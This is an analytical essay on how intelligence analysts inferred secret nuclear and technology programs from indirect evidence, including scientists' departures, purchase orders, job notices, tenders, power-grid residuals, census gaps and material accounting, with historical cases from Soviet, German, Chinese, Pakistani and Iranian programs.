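When the war ended, American and British forces interned the scientists they thought most important to the German program, but Soviet teams recruited or seized others. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl of the Auer Company had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues who had worked on uranium metal. Four days after Hiroshima, the British passed on a report that Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had discovered the gaseous diffusion method of separating isotopes, had flown to Moscow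 four weeks earlier.

The Soviets were recruiting many hundreds of Germans and Austrians for all sorts of programs, so a scientist's move to the Soviet Union did not by itself point to work on a bomb. Lowenhaupt describes how analysts sorted the recruits by their known skills and by the leaders they gathered around. By the end of 1945 the analysts knew that well over a hundred technicians were forming groups for atomic work, but not what each group would do or where.

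The Soviet scientists sent to recruit Germans could have provided another clue. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, reports that about 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany in 1945, when the Soviet Union's only atomic laboratory had a staff of fewer than 100. He infers that work at the laboratory must have almost stopped for two months. Some of the visitors wore the uniforms of secret police colonels. Western intelligence knew that a "Colonel Kikoin" had persuaded Hertz to go to the Soviet Union, but did not learn that Isaak Kikoin was in charge of gaseous diffusion research in Moscow until a Soviet scientist defected in 1949.

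Most of what the analysts learned about the Germans' whereabouts came from intercepted letters. From 1947 the letters all had the same Moscow post box as a return address, and censors removed anything sensitive but left in descriptions of the weather. In 1948 a group of biophysicists under Hans Born left its known location near Moscow. British analysts compared the group's remarks about the weather with charts for the same days, and after about a dozen comparisons only one stretch of the Urals fitted them all. One letter also described the journey there, which included a day in a city with an underground railway (only Moscow had one), a night in a large town, five more hours by train and two by bus. The analysts used timetables to place the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, where a reactor had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Returning prisoners of war later confirmed the location.

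American analysts located the main Soviet laboratory using the 1951 Moscow telephone directory. They rearranged it by number and street address, then looked up an address that a 1944 newspaper had given for "Laboratory No. 2". Several hundred people shared the three telephone numbers there, including Igor Kurchatov and Georgy Flerov, the physicist who had noticed the missing American papers.

Lowenhaupt thinks the early results of this tracking were largely what encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. The August 1949 test still came as a surprise because plutonium production was much further along than analysts had thought. One likely reason for the underestimate is that the Germans saw only part of the program. According to the CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, employing the Germans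 freed Soviet scientists for more sensitive work such as weapons development, and the Soviets seldom shared their results with the Germans.

According to the same assessment, the Soviets took the Germans at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, off all classified work in the autumn of 1952 and let them publish for the first time since their arrival. An analyst counting papers would have seen their names return just as their secret work ended. The first group went home in March 1955.

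### Chinese physicists who disappeared at home

Chinese bomb scientists disappeared inside their own country, whereas the Germans' letters had to cross a border, where Western services could intercept them. Liu recounts in *How China's 'father of 2 bombs' only emerged from the shadows* that when Deng Jiaxian joined the program, six years before the first Chinese test in October 1964, he could not tell his closest family what he would be doing or where. Caixin Global's *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* (2019) reports that Yu Min, who led early research on the hydrogen bomb, stayed anonymous for more than 30 years, until the government declassified files in 1998.

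Yu's work would have been hard to detect even for someone who knew his name. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), officials set up a hydrogen bomb theory group in December 1960 inside the existing Institute of Atomic Energy, so as not to distract the people building the first atomic bomb elsewhere. A physicist at that institute could join the group without changing his address. Peking University notes that Yu gave up basic physics for weapons work. An outsider could have noticed that change only by following his papers, and would then have had to rule out that he had simply lost interest in his old subject.

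Wang Ganchang, another leading nuclear physicist, left on a secret mission in April 1952, days after becoming associate director of the Institute of Modern Physics in Beijing. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang, 2010) explains that Chinese forces in Korea thought the Americans had used "atomic shells" and wanted him to investigate. An outsider who noticed his absence might have mistaken it for a sign of a bomb program. Wang Ganchang did later lead the team that designed and built the Chinese bomb, which was tested in 1964.

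American intelligence knew about the Chinese program but understood it poorly. In April 1962 an official estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962), concluded that the evidence clearly proved China had nuclear and missile programs but was not enough to reconstruct them. Fifteen months later, mainly because of new photography, analysts decided that the effort had been more ambitious than they had thought, according to the Office of the Historian's *Communist China’s Advanced Weapons Program* (1963). Zhan (2007), in *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast of China's Nuclear Weapon*, finds that the Americans got the broad outline right but were wrong about the fissionable material in the first test and underestimated China's ability to develop a hydrogen bomb, which was Yu's subject.

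Weapons scientists can also travel openly as academics. An intelligence official at Los Alamos once escorted five Chinese visitors who seemed to be cheerful academic tourists. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964-1996* reports that within a year or two, all five turned out to be top scientists from China's nuclear weapons laboratories.

### Engineers under false names

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) describes a recent attempt to hide specialists. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. Former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by early 2025, though it had not yet produced working chips. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory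 he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Reuters relied mostly on anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to its questions.

A false name hides an engineer at his new workplace, but his old employer still knows he has left. The project partly avoided this problem by recruiting recent retirees, who had an innocent explanation for leaving. European privacy laws also limit how far ASML can track former staff. Yet Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, was easy to find because his team at a Shanghai institute had filed eight patents on light sources for these machines in 18 months.

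China had also been offering large signing bonuses to chip specialists abroad since 2019, and two ASML employees told Reuters that recruiters from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had approached them since at least 2020. The recruiting showed that China wanted the technology, which was already known, but not how far it had got. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive still said that China would need "many, many years" to develop it. Reuters learned of the prototype from people who knew about the project.

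### From single exits to clusters

An analyst who wants to use departures as evidence should first identify the people whose skills a weapons program needs. Famous professors are the easiest to think of, but a bomb program also needs people like Riehl, who know how to make uranium metal and may work for a company. For each person, she then records several years of normal appearances, such as lectures, conference talks, students supervised and papers.

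Next, the analyst separates individual departures from clusters. A single physicist may leave for any number of reasons, but if ten specialists in one subject leave within a few months, they probably have a common reason. That reason could be a new company, the closure of a laboratory or a war, so she should list the other places they could have gone and look for them there before treating the cluster as a sign of a secret program.

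The analyst also needs to know how many exits to expect by chance. Suppose a country has 10,000 researchers, and 2 percent of them, or 200 people, leave public view in an average year for ordinary reasons such as retirement, illness or a job in industry. If they leave independently, the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 14. The total will then be between 186 and 214 in about two years out of three.

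| Group she watches | Ordinary exits expected | People the project takes | Total | Chance of a total at least that high with no project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 researchers | 200 | 50 | 250 | 0.03% |
| All 10,000 researchers | 200 | 10 | 210 | 25% |
| One specialty of 100 | 2 | 10 | 12 | about 1 in a million |

A project that takes 50 people raises the total by about three and a half standard deviations. That would be hard to attribute to chance, but only if the analyst is sure that the ordinary rate is 2 percent. If she knows only that it lies between 1.5 and 2.5 percent, she should expect between 150 and 250 exits, so a total of 250 could occur without a project. Good records from earlier years would narrow that range, as long as nothing else, such as a change in the retirement age, had altered the rate.

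An analyst can't detect a project that takes ten people from the total number of exits, since one ordinary year in four has 210 or more. The project becomes obvious if all ten come from one specialty of 100 people, where she would expect only two exits. If they come from ten different specialties, each loses about one extra person, and she is unlikely to notice.

As with topics in a count of papers, she must choose the specialty before she sees who has left. If the 10,000 researchers divide into 100 equal specialties, one or two will lose six or more people every year by chance alone. The real number will be higher because people often leave together, for example when a company hires a whole team.

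### The missing American scientists of 2026

In April 2026 many Americans became convinced that a series of deaths and disappearances among scientists was no accident. *Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists* (Tuquero, 2026) describes social media users' claims that the victims all knew secrets about nuclear research and unidentified flying objects. KEYT reported that James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, called a coincidence "very unlikely". The White House said it was working with federal agencies to look for links.

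Nobody defined the group of missing and dead people before counting its members. Briggs counted five missing and five dead in *What Are The Chances Of All These Scientists Dying, Killed, Or Going*, and their jobs ranged from secretary to scientist. One had retired from Los Alamos in 2017, and another tested cancer treatments for a drug company. Three had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but Axios' *What to know about the missing scientists alarming Congress* (2026) found no indication that they had shared a project. Two of those three died in 2023 and 2024, and the third went missing in 2025. Campbell points out in *Mysterious NASA Deaths! (Or Maybe Not...)* that some of the deaths were not mysterious. A former classmate killed the fusion researcher Nuno Loureiro, for example, and the press covered the case well.

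A post on The NESS (2026) compared the list of 11 cases with a base rate. The United States has about 2 million researchers, and about 25 people per million die each day, so about 73,000 researchers would die in four years. This calculation is crude, because the death rate includes the very old and most researchers have nothing to do with nuclear weapons or space. But even if only 20,000 people counted as nuclear or space scientists, and three in every thousand died each year, there would be 240 deaths in four years from which a list of 11 could be drawn.

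The FBI said it had no evidence connecting the cases, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link in Cases of Missing And Dead*, although agencies were still investigating several of them. Skeptic's *The Mystery of Missing and Dead Scientists, Explained* went further and called the pattern random. That is probably right about the list as a whole, though each case could still have its own cause. But a death rate can't explain the people who were still missing. The relevant baseline for them is how often people of similar age and habits disappear and are not found.

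## Reading purchases and job advertisements

The German specialists who went to the Soviet Union in 1945 needed large amounts of very pure calcium to make uranium metal. The Soviets ordered it from a factory in East Germany. American and British analysts who had been reading the specialists' letters used those orders to find where the metal was made. But most orders for calcium have nothing to do with bombs, so the analysts first had to work out whether these were unusual.

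### What makes an order informative

A purchase is strong evidence if the product has few uses outside weapons programs. Vacuum pumps and AI chips are weaker evidence, because meat packers also buy the pumps and thousands of ordinary customers buy the chips. Even a common product can be informative if someone orders far more than civilian industry needs, or asks for a specification ordinary customers would not pay for. But specifications can mislead, as in the dispute over whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges or rockets.

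The buyer also matters. A tractor factory has no obvious reason to want equipment for measuring isotopes. The seller has more reason to worry if a trading company places the order and will not name the customer. Iraq bought much of its equipment through such companies before 1991. But a manufacturer may also use an intermediary to hide a new product from its competitors.

These signs are more useful together. Suppose a company that sells vacuum pumps receives 501 orders in a year, one of them from a weapons program. That order has a rare specification, which ten of the 500 civilian orders share. An investigator who picks one of these 11 orders at random has a 9 percent chance of finding the program. If only one in 20 civilian orders is as large as the program's, and size is unrelated to specification, then on average only half an order out of the ten will also match on size, and the chance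 rises to about 67 percent. However, customers with demanding specifications may also tend to buy in bulk. If half of the ten orders are that large, the chance is only 17 percent.

### Heavy water and Czechoslovak uranium

By the end of 1939 physicists in Germany, France and the United States had concluded that heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen, was the most promising moderator for a reactor. Only the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro made it in kilogram quantities. The company had about 200 kilograms in stock and produced 10 kilograms a month for scientific research.

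In January 1940 the German chemical group IG Farben ordered 25 kilograms of heavy water from Norsk Hydro in Norway, offered to buy the entire stock and asked what it would cost to increase production tenfold. According to the French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt, whose account appears in *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995), Norsk Hydro asked what the heavy water was for, IG Farben avoided answering, and Norsk Hydro refused the order. The company also told its French bank about the order in confidence, according to Bhys, in *The Perilous Mission of a Paris Banker during the ‘Phoney War’*. The bank's Jacques Allier then went to Oslo for the French armaments ministry and borrowed the whole stock, 185.5 kilograms.

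When the Germans tried to order the entire stock of heavy water, Frédéric Joliot could guess why because he needed it for the same experiment. He was right that they were trying to start a chain reaction, but the order was much weaker evidence that they were building a bomb. His own team also wanted the entire stock, and it was far from building one.

No one could have judged the size of the German project from the order either. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, estimate that it employed fewer than 100 people and cost about 10 million reichsmarks over the whole war, a thousandth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. They also offer their own reinterpretation, arguing that the scientists did no work on a bomb and deliberately avoided progress. The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes takes the more usual view that the Germans considered a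 bomb and had given it up by the autumn of 1942.

The Allies did not know this, and between November 1942 and February 1944 they carried out four operations against the Norwegian heavy water. Forty-one soldiers and airmen died in the first, which did not reach the plant. Grimnes concludes that the operations probably hindered German reactor research but did not affect Germany's earlier decision not to build a bomb.

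A halt in uranium sales provided an earlier clue. In the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein wrote that he understood Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested a connection with research in Berlin, where the son of a senior German official belonged to an institute that was repeating American work on uranium.

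The halt in sales had several possible innocent explanations. Manufacturers used uranium to colour ceramic glazes, and a country preparing for war might hold back any scarce material. Einstein also gave no figures for earlier sales. But Einstein's guess was broadly right. Abraham Esau, who was responsible for physics at the Reich Research Council, had called a meeting of experts on fission in April. Popp and de Klerk report that over the next few months he secured some uranium for research and an export ban on uranium compounds. At that stage the ban protected the supplies of a small group of academics, and the army had only just set up its own nuclear section.

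### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin that a former IG Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day. He thought the Soviets wanted it for slowing neutrons. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* explains that American analysts realized it was for turning uranium oxide into metal, because the Auer Company had used calcium that way during the war. Auer's uranium specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, was now in the Soviet Union with his team.

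By mid-January the analysts had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, purified by distillation. They then asked engineers and manufacturers how much civilian industry used.

| Use | Amount per month | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Radio tubes, wartime Germany | about 5 tons | 95% pure metal |
| Railway bearings, wartime Germany | about 20 tons | alloys with aluminium or zinc |
| All non-atomic uses, United States | 0.25 to 0.4 tons | metal |
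| Soviet order at Bitterfeld | 30 tons | distilled metal |

The quantity alone might have left some doubt, since German industry had used a fair amount of calcium in alloys, but the purity was harder to explain. Frank Spedding, an American expert on uranium metal, told the analysts that boron was the worst impurity because it absorbs neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. The Soviets specified less than one part per million of boron, a limit that a maker of railway bearings would not have needed. The British also surveyed civilian uses across Europe to check that the calcium was not a false lead. A report from the time, later published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, called it a "virtual certainty" that the metal was for processing uranium or thorium.

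Finding the destination took longer. The first informant had named Zaporozhe, in Ukraine, but the Soviets were sending equipment from a magnesium plant there. Other reports mentioned Leningrad, Kiev and Magnitogorsk. The best evidence pointed to Elektrostal, a steel town about 40 miles east of Moscow. A scientist whom the Soviets had tried to recruit said he had met Riehl there, and Riehl's former secretary had received a letter postmarked in the town. An older British report mentioned three carloads of uranium ore arriving there from Czechoslovakia. A source inside the Bitterfeld plant later provided papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Riehl could have been working in just a laboratory, so the carloads of ore and calcium were the evidence that the town had a factory.

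The analysts were less successful at estimating when the Soviets would have a bomb. In June 1947 they calculated that the calcium could support two reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, but they thought the Soviets had too little uranium ore for that. By mid-1949 they estimated that the distilled calcium could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but that the Soviets had enough ore for only 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. They gave the ore estimate more weight and assumed a smaller program. They expected the first Soviet test in mid-1950 at the earliest and more probably in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949.

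Lowenhaupt blames what he calls hubris. His colleagues had not seriously considered that the Soviets might have planned their orders competently and found more ore than the Americans knew about. They also misread a change in the specifications. In February 1947 the Soviets replaced purity limits based on theory with more realistic ones, and the analysts took this to mean that the Soviets had been measuring neutrons in a small mock-up. In fact, the first Soviet research reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946.

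According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, the CIA office that wrote general estimates failed to consider the calcium evidence. Three days before President Truman announced that the Soviets had tested a bomb, the office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

A halt in orders can also be misleading, because the buyer may have learned to make the product itself. Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium from July 1948 to August 1949. The analysts concluded that a distillation plant in the Soviet Union had started up, and Lowenhaupt still thought so years later. Without that explanation, the halt could have looked like a setback for the Soviet program.

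### Thorium for toothpaste

The Auer Company also caused a false alarm. In autumn 1944 the Alsos mission, the Allied team investigating German atomic research, learned that Auer had taken over the French company Terres-Rares and shipped its large stock of thorium to Germany. A reactor can convert thorium into fissile uranium-233, so the shipment suggested that the Germans were further ahead than anyone had thought.

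ORAU's *Alsos and the Nazi Thorium* (1996) retells the account by Samuel Goudsmit, the Alsos mission's scientific head, of how investigators traced the thorium. They found the Paris office empty. An Auer chemist named Petersen had gone to the French-German border to look for some missing rail cars of thorium, and the Allies captured him there with a suitcase of documents showing that he had recently visited Hechingen, a town rumoured to be connected with atomic research. He said he had been visiting his mother, who did live there.

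Hechingen also turned out to have an atomic laboratory, with an experimental reactor in a cave nearby. The rumour about the town and Petersen's innocent explanation were both true. An analyst who had added his visit to the evidence about the thorium would have become more confident in a false conclusion.

The investigators eventually discovered that Auer expected to lose its military business in peacetime and wanted to sell cosmetics and other consumer goods, including thorium toothpaste, for which it held a patent. Radium toothpaste was already on sale. Atlas Obscura's *Raw thorium. Good for your teeth or fuel for Hitler's bombs?* quotes Goudsmit as saying that Auer had been "impressed by American methods of advertising", such as Bob Hope's endorsement of a toothpaste said to contain "irium", which did not exist.

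Several of the usual signs were present. The quantity was large, the buyer worked on uranium, and wartime Germany had no obvious civilian need for so much thorium. But Auer had made its name with gas mantles, the glowing covers of gas lamps, which contain thorium, so the purchase was much less surprising than it would have been from a newcomer. A survey of current demand, like the one for calcium, would have missed the innocent explanation because the toothpaste was not yet on the market. The investigators had to find someone who knew Auer's plans.

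### Pakistani inverters and Iranian telexes

A gas centrifuge needs an inverter, a device that changes the frequency of its electricity supply. At the ordinary 50 hertz (cycles per second), a simple motor turns at no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute. At 1,000 hertz it can reach 60,000, which is in the range centrifuges need.

In the late 1970s Pakistan was buying inverters from the British branch of the American company Emerson Electric. *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023) summarises a New York Times report that British officials discovered one purchase in 1977 and learned that Pakistan was trying to buy more. At least one order had come through an intermediary. Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978) records that the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked in Parliament about inverters that the German company TEAM had bought to supply to Pakistan. The government replied that the equipment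 had not needed an export licence at the time.

*Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary of a page from a Foreign Office file, describes a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters and reports that the way the buyer had written the specifications suggested a nuclear use. *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) explains, however, that the patented features of Emerson's design were not specific to centrifuges, so the design itself could not show what the inverters were for. A ban was also less likely to work because the buyer already had similar inverters and engineers trained to use them, and could probably have had more made by an ordinary electronics company.

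The purchases revealed centrifuge work that other intelligence had missed. According to *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, when a British diplomat raised the inverters with the State Department, Locke told him that the Americans had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges. Each order looked more ordinary by itself than alongside the others. By November 1978, according to the State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978), the British had concluded that Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases were for a centrifuge plant to make weapons-grade uranium.

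On 9 November Britain began to require licences for inverters with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. By then, a third of Emerson's order had left for Pakistan, according to a question from Allaun in Hansard (*HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W*, 1979). In December the CIA warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it lacked. The National Security Archive judges the British action "too little, too late". The inference about centrifuges was correct. Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

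The Iranian purchases are a less settled case. In 2012 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published an analysis of some 1,600 telexes, mostly from the early 1990s. The telexes concerned orders by the Physics Research Center, a military-linked body in Tehran. Many of the orders went out under the name of Sharif University of Technology. They included magnets, vacuum equipment, a balancing machine and fluorine. A university could use any of these, but all of them are also useful for enriching uranium with centrifuges.

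Iran had told the IAEA that such equipment was for teaching and research. This was somewhat plausible because the centre's former head had also been a professor at the university, and in 2008 the agency found his answers "not inconsistent" with the stated use. The institute inferred from the telexes that the military had been running its own enrichment effort alongside the civilian one.

Later findings support part of this. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and traced its organisation to the Physics Research Center. But the agency did not confirm a separate military enrichment program. Some of the equipment may have gone to the civilian program, which was also developing centrifuges in secret, or to the university. To settle the question, inspectors would have to find out where each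 item ended up.

### Vacancy notices

There seems to be no well-documented case of job advertisements alone exposing a secret nuclear weapons program. They can still help an analyst decide where to look, particularly when an employer wants an unusual combination of skills. If one small company advertises for specialists in vacuum systems, fluorine chemistry and fast-spinning rotors, it might be building centrifuges, or it might be making pumps for chip factories, which requires the same three skills. The analyst could check whether the company sells such pumps and whether competing pump makers hire for the same skills.

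A job advertisement that requires a security clearance shows that the work involves secrets, but usually not what they are. Some American advertisements require a Q clearance, which the Department of Energy uses for access to nuclear weapons information. But guards and electricians at well-known laboratories may need one too.

Growth in staff can indicate the size of a project, if the analyst measures it correctly. A company that advertises 40 posts a month instead of 20 may be expanding, losing twice as many people as before, or advertising the same posts repeatedly. Counting current employees on professional networking sites avoids some of these problems, but people on secret projects may not list their jobs.

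The best evidence that job advertisements can reveal a hidden government effort comes from hacking. In January 2020 an anonymous group of researchers called Intrusion Truth identified 13 companies on the Chinese island of Hainan advertising for people with offensive hacking skills. The advertisements were almost identical, and the companies shared contact details and had little other presence online. The group concluded that the companies were fronts for a state hacking team. In July 2021 American prosecutors charged three Chinese state security officers and a hacker, and named one of the companies, Hainan Xiandun, as a front.

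An indictment is only an accusation, but this one supports the group's inference. The hackers' attacks were already known, so the job notices only helped to show who was behind them. The companies also made an avoidable mistake by reusing the same text. A careful employer can write a vague notice or approach people privately, as the Chinese chip project did with former ASML engineers.

### Chinese military tenders

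The Chinese military publishes many of its purchases so that companies will compete for them. A tender notice invites bids and describes what the buyer wants, and an award notice names the winner and often the price. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment, about 0.5 percent of them. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and found that most of the suppliers were young private companies, not the big state-owned arms makers.

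Records like these help identify who supplies the military and what it buys openly. They are less useful for detecting its most secret projects, since sensitive contracts may never be published. Tenders also show what a buyer wanted, which is not always what it received.

Tenders helped to expose a secret Chinese reactor. In November 2024 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California reported on a site in the mountains near Leshan, in Sichuan province. They had suspected from satellite images that China was building a reactor there to make plutonium or tritium for nuclear weapons. Procurement documents then connected the project with a ship design institute responsible for aircraft carriers, and described reactor equipment for a large surface warship. The researchers concluded that the reactor was a prototype for a nuclear-powered carrier. They would have been right about the military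 reactor from the images alone, but wrong about its purpose.

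## Finding what official totals leave out

An order for calcium or a tender for a reactor shows an analyst one part of a program. She can also start with a total that should include the whole program, such as the electricity a region generates, and subtract every use she can identify. She then has to work out what could account for the remainder, called the residual.

A residual contains everything the analyst failed to count, whether secret or not. Electricity that no known customer uses may be going to a hidden factory, but power lines also lose some of it as heat, and no list of customers is complete.

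### Small errors in large numbers

Suppose a region's power stations generate 6,000 megawatts, and its homes, railways and known factories use 5,700. That leaves 300 megawatts. If each figure could be wrong by 3 percent, the total is uncertain by 180 megawatts and the known use by 171. When two such errors are independent, the error in the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

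√(180² + 171²) ≈ 248 megawatts

The residual could therefore be from about 50 to 550 megawatts. Errors of 3 percent in the two large numbers produce an error of 83 percent in the residual. If both errors are at their limits and both reduce the residual, the region has no spare power.

If the known customers used only 4,500 megawatts, the residual would be 1,500, with an error of about 225, or 15 percent of the residual. The method works best when the program accounts for a large share of the total. An analyst can often increase that share by choosing a smaller total, such as regional rather than national electricity figures for Oak Ridge. A centrifuge plant uses so little power that no choice of region would reveal it.

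Adding up many separate estimates also helps if their errors are independent. If the 5,700 megawatts come from 57 customers who use 100 each, and each estimate is off by 3 percent in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the sum is uncertain by only about 23 megawatts. They don't cancel if the analyst made the same mistake every time, for example by assuming all the factories ran two shifts a day when they ran three.

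### The Urals power grid

In the late 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much electricity three nuclear sites in the Urals used, because the output of an enrichment plant is proportional to the power it consumes. The agency's economists tried to work this out by estimating how much power the region generated and subtracting what ordinary customers used. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, tried to trace the lines that fed the sites. According to Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, managers doubted that either method, or both together, would produce reliable figures.

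In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

Reeves recognised one panel as the Kama hydroelectric station because a Soviet trade journal had printed the same arrangement of lines. He learned which stations Kama was connected to from press reports of new power lines. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators and checked this against two stations that a British delegation had visited. These had five and eight generators, which matched the number of dots.

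The nuclear sites appeared to be large substations that no city needed. To find out how much power reached them, Reeves had to resolve a discrepancy between the technical press, which had reported two high-voltage lines from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, and the diagram, which showed only one arriving from the north. A book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant, well short of Sverdlovsk. Pictures from a camera balloon then showed that the route bypassed the industrial city of Nizhniy Tagil. The power station therefore existed to supply the enrichment plant and an unidentified nuclear complex beside it.

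In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the enrichment plant used 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent. He estimated 150 megawatts for the plutonium site at Kyshtym and up to 100 for the unidentified complex. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed the enrichment plant, and the pictures showed his figure for it was only about 10 percent too high.

Subtracting ordinary demand from total supply could hardly have matched the accuracy of Reeves's estimate. The CIA's later study *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* estimated that the region had about 6,500 megawatts of generating capacity. With a total that large, the economists would have needed to know both supply and ordinary demand to within about 2 percent to get an error as small as Reeves's 150 megawatts. Reeves could follow the power lines to the plant, so he did not need to know what every steelworks used. But his work took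 eight months and drew on more than 100 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, along with prisoners' reports and local photographs.

Even a good figure for power did not show what a site was for. The U-2 photographs revealed that the unidentified complex made and stored nuclear weapons.

### Cities missing from the census

All three sites had closed cities beside them. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal, the Soviet Union built ten closed nuclear cities and left them off its maps. A census might reveal such cities. If a region's population is larger than the sum of its listed towns and villages, the remaining people must live somewhere unlisted. This difference should be unusually precise, because the total and the parts come from the same count. If census takers miss 1,000 people in a listed town, the regional total and the sum of the listed places are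 both 1,000 too low, so the difference stays the same.

Soviet statisticians defeated this method by adding the hidden residents to other cities. In *Paradoxes of Population Accounting of Closed Cities in the USSR*, Raisikh reconstructed the populations of 46 closed settlements in Russia and of the 89 cities where their residents were officially counted. The closed settlements, which included naval and missile bases, had more than a million residents. The censuses counted most residents of the nuclear cities in a different region, and so consistently overstated the populations of eight regions and understated those of six.

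An analyst who added up the towns' populations would therefore have found nobody missing. There seems to be no well-documented case of an outsider discovering a nuclear city this way, although the CIA knew about several from other evidence, such as the letters that led to Kyshtym.

She might have done better by comparing the census with other figures that depend on population, such as housing. Raisikh's reconstruction used the number of apartments built in each closed settlement. A foreign analyst could have looked instead for listed cities with too many people for their housing. If statisticians had added 80,000 people to a city of 400,000, it would have seemed to have 20 percent more people per apartment than it really did. But they usually added people to regional capitals, and in a city of two million the same addition would have been only 4 percent.

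Russia disclosed the hidden towns and their populations in 1994. In *Population Trends in the Russian Federation*, Tolts then re-estimated the 1989 urban populations of 14 regions whose figures had been distorted. Lappo and Poljan report that scholars had to revise some of their assumptions about how the Soviet Union was settled.

### Weapons in Soviet machinery output

The Soviet government published a defence budget that was plainly too small for its armed forces. The CIA estimated the real cost mainly by counting weapons and soldiers and multiplying by prices. William Lee, a former CIA analyst, instead took the Soviet Union's total output of machinery, subtracted the machines that went to farms, factories and households, and treated the residual as weapons.

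Machinery was a sensible total to choose because weapons made up a larger share of it than of national output. According to a declassified CIA assessment, military procurement took more than 25 percent of machinery production but no more than 7 percent of national output. Suppose national output is 100 units, of which 28 are machinery, including 7 of weapons. If the total and the civilian part each have a 3 percent error, subtracting civilian output from national output gives a weapons estimate of 7 plus or minus 4, while subtracting civilian machinery from all machinery gives 7 plus or minus 1.

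The real errors were much larger. Soviet output figures could count an engine when it left the engine works and again inside the finished tractor, which inflated the total. Prices were a more serious problem. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* put Soviet defence spending at about 8 percent of national output in rouble prices but 11 percent in dollar prices. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* could give only a range for defence's share of machinery output, about 20 to 30 percent. Analysts also disagreed about growth. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* cited Lee in suggesting that the usual estimate for the 1970s, 4 to 5 percent a year, might be too low.

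In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of defence's share of Soviet output, mainly because it had learned that weapons cost more roubles than it had assumed. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the previously published figure. Lee had been right that most of the spending was hidden, but his residual could not establish the true amount. Gorbachev's figure could not establish it either, because the state set the prices of the weapons it bought.

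### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

Nuclear material accounting is the most formal version of the method. Accountants start with all the plutonium or highly enriched uranium a country has produced, subtract what it has used in tests, lost in waste or transferred elsewhere, and compare the result with what it has in stock. The National Academies report that when the United States did this for its own plutonium, it came up 2.8 tons short, or 2.5 percent of production. By the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure of 8 kilograms for a first bomb, that would be enough for 350 bombs. The gap came from measurement and record-keeping errors, overestimates of what the reactors had made and underestimates of what had gone into waste.

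The National Academies' panel thought these uncertainties could not be much smaller than 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium. As of 2005, uncertainties of that size amounted to enough material for about 2,000 first bombs in Russia but only about two in Pakistan.

But a government could not safely hide that much. Suppose inspectors estimate a stock of 100 tons to within 2 tons, and become suspicious if the government declares less than 98. A government that hides 0.4 tons has a 94 percent chance of escaping suspicion, but one that hides the full 2 tons has only a 50 percent chance. The panel judged that Russia and the United States could each confidently hide enough material for several hundred weapons, and Britain, France and China enough for one or two dozen.

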